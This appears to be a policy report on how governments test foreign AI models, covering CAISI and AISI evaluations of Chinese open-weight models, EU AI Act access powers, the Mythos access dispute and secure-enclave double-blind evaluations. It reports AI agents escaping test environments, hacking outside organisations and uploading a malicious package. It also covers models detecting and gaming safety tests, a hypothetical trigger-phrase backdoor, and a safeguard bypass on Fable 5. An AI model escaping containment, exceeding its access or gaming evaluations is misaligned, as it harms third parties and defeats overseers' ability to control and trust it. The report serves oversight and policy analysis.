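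Testing a downloaded model has much the same strengths and weaknesses as testing tablets, but it is easier in one respect. Copies of a weights file with the same digital fingerprint are identical, so a result for one copy holds for all of them, whereas tablets vary from batch to batch.

A model can also have hidden behaviour that nobody tests for. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that their behaviour can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. Suppose a developer trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular phrase. The model would pass every test that did not include the phrase. An American model could be trained this way too, but an American evaluator could at least ask the developer for its training records.

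Without those records, an evaluator must rely on what the developer chooses to publish about how it built the model. NVIDIA's information page for GLM-5.2 lists the amount of training text, how Z.ai collected it and how it labelled it as "Undisclosed". DeepSeek has revealed more. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it trained the base version of its V3 model only on web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

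The House committee takes a harsher view and attributes much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models. CAISI's benchmarks can't settle this dispute because they measure how well a model solves a problem. A model that learned from stray web pages might score the same as one whose developer deliberately copied a rival.

An evaluator who depends on downloads also sees only the models that the developer releases. By contrast, after AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it received access to a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. AISI could not have downloaded that version, because Anthropic does not publish its models' weights. Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai may have stronger models that they have not released, and CAISI's tests do not show whether they do.

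### What open weights make possible

With open weights, anyone with enough computing power can check a government's result. The private evaluator Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and tested it on three sets of hacking tasks, some involving real software. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong technical skill, with the best results on short, well-defined tasks. An evaluator can also run better tests on the same weights a year later, even if the developer has since changed its online service.

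Open weights also let an evaluator examine a model's internal activity, which may become more important as Chinese models learn to recognise tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that within months Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as American models. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Anthropic has run an experiment that suppressed such suspicions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a foreign evaluator could repeat it on V4 Pro using the model's weights.

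CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2's refusals held up against cleverly worded prompts, but chose not to retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which an attacker might do. It warned that its results were therefore only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Retraining would probably have made little difference to the hacking results, since GLM-5.2 did not refuse those tasks. The biology results leave more doubt, because an attacker who retrained the model might get answers that CAISI did not.

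The safeguards also complicate comparisons with American models. CAISI tested the hacking ability of closed American models with their outer filters switched off, but a criminal with an ordinary account gets the filtered version. Anyone can run GLM-5.2 without filters, so the gap between what criminals can do with the Chinese and American models is probably smaller than the gap in scores.

Most of these advantages disappear when an evaluator can use a model only through the developer's API. The institutes were probably in that position with K3, since they published four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The developer can change or filter the model, or close the evaluator's account. It can also read the questions, so a private test may not stay private. CAISI avoided Z.ai's and DeepSeek's APIs when it tested GLM-5.2, and cautioned that tests of those services might give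 different results, especially for security and safeguards. Its findings therefore may not apply to someone who uses DeepSeek's own app.

### Criticism and replies

Only the few organisations that hold CAISI's private benchmarks can repeat those tests. DeepSeek and other outsiders have to trust that the questions are fair and that CAISI marked the answers correctly. But the answers to public tests can end up in a model's training data, and V4 Pro's results suggest why private tests are needed. V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's set, which included two private benchmarks. DeepSeek may have picked flattering tests, or V4 Pro may have seen some of the public questions in training.

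CAISI could also be accused of choosing its tests selectively. It says it committed to the whole set before seeing the results. One of its charts shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged, but a table on the same page gives all nine. Outsiders still have to trust CAISI that the commitment came first. It could remove the doubt by publishing a fingerprint of the test files before each evaluation, which would serve the same purpose as a trial register in medicine.

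The cost comparison in the 2025 report was weaker. CAISI found that one American model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. As CryptoRank reported, CAISI used the companies' API prices, although users can run DeepSeek's models on their own hardware. That hardware costs money too, so API prices are a reasonable measure for most customers. But CryptoRank also reported that DeepSeek more than halved its prices at about the time the report came out, which made the finding out of date almost at once.

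By May 2026 CAISI had found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini was the only model left after CAISI excluded American models that performed much worse or cost much more per token. AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. The size of the saving therefore depended heavily on which American model each institute chose.

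Officials have also claimed more than the tests support. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, Howard Lutnick, who oversees CAISI as commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were weaker and easier to hijack, but that can't show that foreign models in general are dangerous to rely on.

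CAISI's later reports are harder to dismiss as propaganda because they include findings that favour the Chinese models, such as V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. The agreement between CAISI and AISI about GLM-5.2's hacking ability is even stronger evidence against that charge. But the two institutes work closely together, so a result from an evaluator in a country with no stake in the rivalry would be more persuasive.

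American pressure for faster results could make the tests less reliable. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. A translation of its proposals appeared on the Chinese site Huxiu as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The Chinese editors called the proposals a product of confrontational thinking and warned readers not to take them as objective fact. The deadline would also leave little time for testing. CAISI needed 22 days for GLM-5.2, and in the week after K3's launch the two institutes managed only one benchmark and one simulated network. A three-day assessment would probably cover even less, and officials might quote it just as confidently.

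### Help from Chinese developers

Moonshot has volunteered some information that a foreign evaluator would want. When it launched an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026, it described how it had measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this account unusually frank for a product launch, but noted that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights came out. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI promised to release the weights by 4 November.

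With the weights, CAISI could run ExploitBench on both K3 and K3.1 Pro to see how much skill remained. It could also retrain K3.1 Pro on hacking material to measure how quickly the skill returned. AISI has reported that a related safeguard in biological models, leaving dangerous material out of the training data, may not survive further training. Evaluators can still use Moonshot's disclosure to decide what to test, and it includes a figure they can check.

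A Chinese evaluator would find it harder to examine American models in return. It could download gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and test it as CAISI tested GLM-5.2. But the leading American models are closed, so to test them it would need an account with the developer or an invitation from it, and the US government might object to either.

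## The European Union's attempts to examine American models

Testing a closed model requires either the developer's consent or a law that compels access. The European Commission has tried both on American companies. In the spring of 2026 it repeatedly asked Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed the White House. Since 2 August it has also been able to use the AI Act to demand access to general-purpose models on the EU market. Its officials still lack authority in California, as FDA inspectors do in Hyderabad.

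### How the AI Act reaches a company in California

The Act applies to developers that offer their models in the EU, wherever their offices are. The Next Web, a technology news site, quoted Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin: "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach." A developer becomes a provider under the Act when it puts a model on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it, so the Commission has someone there to deal with.

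Four articles set out what the Commission can do to such a provider, mostly through its AI Office.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to check whether the provider complies with the Act |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The documents were insufficient, or the aim is to investigate a systemic risk |
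| 93 | Request that the provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the Act or refused a request, intentionally or negligently |

A systemic risk is one that comes from the most capable models and could affect the EU's market or society as a whole. The AI Office may investigate one on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, a group of outside experts. Under Article 92, a request for access must state its legal basis, reasons and deadline, and the fine for refusing. Before requesting access, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" to ask the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

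Article 93 uses the word "request" even for taking a model off the market, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. Under Article 101, it can also fine a provider for refusing access or supplying misleading information, without first showing that the model is dangerous. For a developer with worldwide sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. American courts generally do not enforce other governments' fines, so the threat depends on the developer having money or customers in Europe.

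### What the Commission can ask to see

The Act barely defines access beyond APIs and source code. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Article 2 lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the running system's state. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. This is white-box access, which few outside evaluators of closed models have had.

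The provider must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can specify how fast the model has to respond and how many requests it must handle. These requirements affect how long a test takes. Suppose the AI Office wants to run a four-hour hacking exercise 300 times, enough to rule out a success rate above 1 per cent if every attempt fails. That is 1,200 hours of testing, so the office would need to run at least four attempts at once to finish in two weeks. If the provider allowed only one at a time, the test would take about seven weeks.

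The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This would keep private test questions from the provider, but evaluators working through the provider's own systems would have trouble confirming that the logging was off.

These powers could do much to establish what a model can do. Access to the hosting infrastructure could also help show whether the tested model is the one customers use. The powers are less useful for checking whether the provider's test records are complete, because Article 92 gives access to the model and not to the company's files. The Commission has to request those files under Article 91, and the provider's staff search for them. Their selection may leave out a great deal, as OpenAI's first one for METR did. The Commission could fine a company for an incomplete answer, but only if it noticed that something was missing.

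Articles 3 and 4 cover the independent experts who may test a model on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can choose them from its scientific panel or through an open call. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert in writing. Applied strictly, the 12-month test would count against many of the best-qualified experts, because private evaluators get most of their experience under agreements with developers. The Commission can still appoint these experts, because the regulation only requires it to consider such contracts.

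Article 5 lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the Act.

### No right of entry

Neither Article 92 nor any of the regulation's 15 articles lets officials enter a developer's premises, in California or in Europe. The Commission's competition investigators can search company offices inside the EU, but the AI Office has to examine models remotely. FDA staff also had to inspect factories remotely during the pandemic, although a login to the real model is much more useful than video from a camera the factory controls.

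A developer could still invite the AI Office in. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asked experts for input on "embedded evaluations" of the most capable models. The phrase suggests testers who work inside the company, as METR's did at OpenAI.

The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access, but fining it for past conduct is slow. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, and give it access to the evidence. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. The FDA's pursuit of Ranbaxy took almost eight years, which would have been within the ten-year limit, but a frontier model may be obsolete after one year.

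### Asking for Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Britain's AISI found that the preview version completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70 per cent of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before criminals had anything as capable. European authorities were mostly left out. The Decoder reported that Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. The German agency had not been able to test the model.

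The Commission asked for access for weeks and got none. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 May that officials had met the company four or five times. By then OpenAI was sharing its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office and with European businesses and governments, and had promised briefings from its engineers. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's dealings with governments, said that companies like his "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". The offer also made OpenAI look more cooperative than its main rival.

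Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, gave two possible reasons for Anthropic's reluctance, both of which could be true. The US government opposed wider access on security grounds. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, also thought Anthropic might be limiting the model to the best testers to reduce the risk of leaks, and called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with the British institute. If Law was right, Britain's technical reputation won it access that the EU could not get despite its much larger market.

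Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained that until 2 August the AI Office could engage with providers only informally, so it could not yet compel them. Regnier promised that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. It was unclear whether the law would support this, because the Act's powers concern models that a provider offers in the EU, and Anthropic was not offering Mythos there.

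Meanwhile, thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, calling for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. In late May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco.

Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would use the model securely. An ENISA source told Agence Europe that access was not yet confirmed.

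### The American order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

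The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that all the older and weaker models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

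None of this involved European testers, but the order covered them too. ENISA had been offered access but did not have working access when the letter arrived. Reports show that it was still negotiating in mid-June, although one article in The Next Web listed it among the organisations that lost access. Visiting San Francisco would not have helped, because an ENISA official using Mythos 5 in Anthropic's office would have been a foreign national inside the United States.

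European governments now had to negotiate with Washington. The Commission held talks with the White House, and the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic said those whose access it restored were US organisations.

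The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model or to show it to foreigners in the United States, according to the commerce secretary's letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) stated that the company was still coordinating with the US government on extending Mythos 5 to more partners, both American and foreign. Washington therefore kept a say in who could use Mythos 5 after the legal restriction had ended.

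The Commission had worked since the spring to get Anthropic's consent, but for those 18 days the consent was useless because the company's home government could overrule it. Drug regulators seldom face such direct interference. India has protested against European decisions about its drug makers, and China's data law may stop a company from handing over records, but neither country has routinely forbidden its manufacturers to show foreign regulators the medicine they want to sell.

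The American government also gained better access from the dispute. Anthropic promised it earlier access to new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for their tests. Some of this continued existing cooperation. But the American government, which could switch the product off, had obtained more in under three weeks than the Commission had in months of meetings.

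### What ENISA received in September

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos and more than three months after it made its offer to ENISA. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September and already had GPT-5.6-Cyber.

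ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said exactly which configuration ENISA is testing, so outsiders cannot tell how far its results would apply to the version that other Glasswing partners use. This is the latest public account of the EU's access to Mythos; the White House's change of mind in October concerned the British institute.

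The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* called the arrangement one of the first clear examples of the system the AI Act was meant to create. That seems too generous, because ENISA helps Europe defend its networks and does not supervise AI developers. It got the model through a programme Anthropic runs, on terms Anthropic agreed to, much as a bank joining Project Glasswing would. The Commission has not said whether its new powers made any difference.

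ENISA's tests could still help the AI Office. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, the tests may show what a criminal could do after getting past Fable's filters. The shared model may also strengthen the Commission's legal position. Fable 5 is on sale in Europe, so the AI Office could argue that Article 92 entitles it to examine the underlying model with Fable's filters off, as Anthropic's own engineers can. Nobody has yet tested that argument, and it would not help with a model that the developer does not offer in Europe in any form.

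ENISA and the Commission are also working on a standard way for European bodies to get access to advanced models. One part is a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. The platform would give Anthropic less reason to worry about leaks and might shorten the next negotiation.

### The first requests under the new powers

The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that by early September the office had sent its first formal requests for information, on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

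In October she said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the Commission asked whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. The questions about external evaluation could be the most useful to other evaluators. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories should bring in independent testers in most cases, and the AI Office can now ask what those testers were allowed to see. But the answers are confidential, so an institute in Nairobi or Tokyo would learn from them only if the Commission published a summary.

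On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. One case was the Hugging Face break-in. In the other, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic also disclosed in September that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library.

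Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The formal requests matter because a company that leaves something out of its answer risks a fine. The Office can also check OpenAI's answers against METR's published report, for example on the number of agents that took part and the dates they were active.

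On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had also asked whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December it had announced no proceedings. Opening proceedings would start the procedure that can end in a fine, but it would not give the AI Office new ways to gather evidence, since the office can already request documents and evaluate models.

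### Whether the Act covers research

The companies have a serious legal defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models before they reach the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore think the Commission has no power over the incidents. The exemption spares universities and small companies from having to satisfy a regulator before they have anything to sell.

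The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Companies can argue that they meant to keep these tests in a closed environment and that an accident does not turn them into real-world tests. The Commission can answer that Hugging Face's systems were real and that this exclusion is meant to protect outsiders. MLex (2026) reported that the law is unclear on models that escape from supposedly contained tests, and that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether to update the law.

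People familiar with the Commission's thinking also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this argument some support, because it requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. But a company can reply that the duty applies only to models it places on the market, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model.

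The Commission's case looks stronger for the models that the companies sell. A small share of OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI could hardly describe the work as testing before release. Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5, which is on sale in Europe. Whatever the legal status of the test, the AI Office could ask whether Anthropic's risk assessment for Fable took account of what Mythos had done on PyPI, and what the company changed afterwards.

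If the lawyers are right about the research model, a developer could do its most dangerous work on models it never sells, and the AI Office would have no power to intervene. Drug law does cover research, because trials expose people to unproven drugs. The FDA does not run trials in China, but it can refuse to consider their data unless the company followed good clinical practice. The EU could likewise make the sale of a model depend on how safely its developer conducts research. That would require a change in the law at a time when the Commission has agreed to cut back parts of the Act to help European companies compete.

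### Banning sales and banning imports

The EU's power to keep a model off its market is its nearest equivalent to an FDA import alert, but the FDA's power is easier to use. The FDA can block a plant's drugs solely because the plant refused an inspection. If an AI developer refuses an evaluation, the Commission can fine it, but the model stays on sale unless the Commission separately acts to remove it and can justify doing so.

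Customs officers cannot stop a closed model at the border, because customers use it over a network, so the Commission would have to make the developer switch it off for Europeans. Anthropic showed in June that a company can do this within hours. A shutdown is also more complete than an import ban on a drug, which leaves existing stock on pharmacy shelves. If the developer has published the weights, a recall achieves very little, since people keep the copies they have downloaded.

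Much of the harm from a ban would also fall on Europe. The June shutdown gave it an idea of what losing a model is like, and politicians as different as France's Gabriel Attal and the Netherlands' Geert Wilders took up calls for European independence in AI, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026). They could blame Washington for the shutdown, but European companies that depended on Fable would blame Brussels if the Commission banned it. Many could switch to another developer's model, but the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic together, and France's Mistral, the EU's leading developer, is well behind both. The Commission would probably have to do what the FDA did with Sun Pharmaceutical and exempt the uses that Europe could not do without, or else restrict only one version of a model.

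This kind of leverage was even harder to apply to Mythos. European banks and governments wanted to use the model to find security flaws in their own systems, but Anthropic was withholding it. The Commission could pressure Anthropic only through the products it did sell in Europe and fines based on its worldwide turnover.

The American government might also retaliate. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. If the Commission fined Anthropic or OpenAI, retaliatory tariffs could cost European exporters far more than the fine raised. The companies know this when they decide how fully to answer the Commission's questions.

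The worst case for the Commission would be a new American order that forbade a developer to give foreigners the access Article 92 required. The developer would almost certainly obey the order, because breaking US export controls could lead to criminal charges, while refusing the Commission would lead to a fine it could probably afford. The Commission could then threaten to take the model off the European market, but an order like the one in June would already have removed it.

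## Testing a model without handing over its weights

Even a developer that is willing to let foreigners test its model, and whose government allows it, will rarely send them the weights. The weights may have cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce, and anyone who copies them has the model for good. The evaluator also has reason to keep its test questions secret. If the developer sees them, it may train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and questions about biological weapons could be dangerous in themselves. Engineers have therefore been looking for ways to run a test in which neither side sees what the other is protecting.

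### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list what the evaluator and the developer each want to keep private and what each needs from the other. In their terms, a privacy problem exists when one side needs something the other wants to keep private, and it is mutual when this is true in both directions. For example, the evaluator needs to know which version it is testing, and can test better if it sees the model's internals. The developer needs to know that the evaluators are staying within agreed limits, but the obvious way to check, watching them work, would reveal the tests.

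Most outside evaluators use the developer's API, so the developer can read every question. The developer can promise not to keep the questions, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

One argument for letting developers see the tests comes from Anthropic, which said after an early audit by the group now called METR that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that a developer can give much of this help by sharing more information about its model instead. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 supports them, since Z.ai helped by publishing a prompt.

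Drug regulators seldom have this problem because their laboratories mostly use published tests. But whoever adulterated the heparin may have chosen the substance because it would pass those tests.

### One evaluation, step by step

The most developed solution is to run the test on a computer that neither side can look inside. A full version would have six steps.

Before the test, the developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the weights, a number that serves as the file's digital fingerprint and is often 256 bits long. Anyone who has the file can calculate the hash, but nobody can work back from it to the weights, and nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash. Publishing it therefore commits the developer to one version of the model.

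One side then rents a machine with protected hardware, often called a secure enclave. The processor encrypts everything it holds in memory, using a key it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown, so the cloud company that owns the machine cannot read the contents. The side that rents the machine can switch it off but has no other privileges.

Before anyone sends a secret, each side must check what software the machine is running, through a process called remote attestation. The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone verify signatures made with it. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, then signs the hashes together with a new random number from each side, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a current one. Each side can build the same software from its public source code, hash it, and check that the hashes match.

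In the fourth step, the developer sends its weights and the evaluator sends its questions, both over encrypted connections. The software inside must hash the weights as they arrive and add the result to the signed report. Otherwise the developer could publish the hash of one file and load another. Both sides must approve all code before it runs, which is awkward if the code is secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) therefore proposes letting each side black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

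The machine runs the tests, releases the agreed results and shuts down. The limit on results protects the developer, because an evaluator could otherwise write code that hides pieces of the weights in its output. Forty pass-or-fail marks can carry at most 40 bits of information, too little to be useful to a thief. Full transcripts could carry much more, but evaluators need them to find crashed runs and cheating, so the two sides have to negotiate how much the machine releases.

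Finally, the servers that answer customers also produce signed reports showing the same hash. Each report can include a key for the encrypted connection, so a customer who checks the report knows which machine the answers come from.

| Step | What it establishes | Whom the two sides must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the hash | The developer has committed to one file | The developer, that this file is its product |
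| Starting the protected machine | The cloud company cannot read the contents | The makers of the processor and the AI chip |
| Remote attestation | Which software is running | The chip makers, and any outside service that checks the signatures |
| Loading weights and tests | The weights match the hash | The people who reviewed the loading software |
| Releasing results | Nothing else has left the machine | Each side's own code reviewers |
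| Checking the public service | Customers get the same weights | The chip makers again, and the developer for any connection nobody checks |

### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, tried part of this in 2024 with staff from Britain's AISI and Anthropic. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that GPT-2, a small model OpenAI had published in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions. The protected machine belonged to Microsoft, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes on a joint call, including 71 seconds of computing. AISI's staff could see the model's entire design, which a developer would not normally allow.

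Google announced the first test with real secrets on 27 August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, put questions from the benchmark maker MLCommons to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions, which no model had ever processed, covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the questions nor the answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights. AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the answers to the MLCommons questions. The technical report contains no scores, so it is evidence about the method but not about the model's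 safety.

AVERI had to trust Google more than the full design would require. Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and checked the attestation. Its engineers also decided that rebuilding the model's software entirely from open-source parts would take too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but an institute that answered to a rival government probably would not have. The 2024 pilot better separated the roles that Google combined, but nothing in it needed protection.

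The 2026 pilot also omitted the first and last steps. Trask and colleagues do not describe a published hash of Gemini's weights or a later check on the version customers use. The pilot kept the questions secret, but outsiders still cannot confirm that the tested model is the one on sale.

### From one chip to a frontier model

The pilot ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the lightest model in a family Google released in 2025, on a single NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google has not published the model's size, but at one byte per weight the chip could hold at most 80 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 13 such chips.

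Newer hardware makes this kind of testing easier. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes protection that covers up to eight linked chips. Eight of its B200 chips have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough to hold a trillion one-byte weights. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models of up to 397 billion weights on such a machine with the protection on and off. The protection slowed well-tuned software by 1 to 3 per cent, and software with standard settings by 30 to 40 per cent. Most of the larger slowdown occurred because the processor sent the AI chip many small instructions, each of which takes longer when encrypted. Grouping the instructions removed most of the delay.

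NVIDIA measured performance losses of 1.0 to 7.5 per cent on a 397-billion-weight model, although it advertises 98 per cent of normal performance in its article. Even with a 7.5 per cent loss, a 1,200-hour test would take only about 97 hours longer. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than speed.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure models that need several machines, and they expect traffic between machines to be harder to handle. Tests of agents would also be harder to run than the pilot's lists of questions. An agent trying to break into a practice network needs tools and other computers to attack, but the protected machine has to block outgoing messages, so the whole practice network would have to be inside the protected environment. Trask and colleagues only speculate about using their method for hacking tests.

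### Trusting the hardware

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, whose chips these pilots and experiments used, are all American. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a manufacturer that colluded with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake machine. An evaluator might then send its secret questions to a machine that others could read, and get false results back. A British institute testing an American model could probably accept that risk, but a Chinese institute testing it would have to trust companies under the same government as the developer. Americans would be just as wary of a signature from a Chinese chip.

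Ordinary mistakes are a more common danger than conspiracies. Meta processes some WhatsApp messages with AI in protected hardware from AMD and NVIDIA so that Meta cannot read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 problems, eight of which could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. Someone with physical access to a machine can also defeat its protection, so *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes closely guarded data centres as safer. SecurityWeek reported that this weakness extends to NVIDIA's chips.

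Reviewing such a system takes time. NCC Group (2025) needed ten consultants and 100 person-days to examine Google's Private AI Compute, another protected service, in a review that excluded the underlying hardware platform. Small institutes could share the work, because anyone who rebuilds the same public software should get the same hashes, and one honest reviewer can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch.

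Commercial demand is also paying for much of the engineering. Google Cloud (2026) announced that it had worked with Apple to run part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers. In August, Google and MLCommons launched a service that tests medical AI on patients' data without exposing the data or the model's code (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*).

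### Checking which model an API serves

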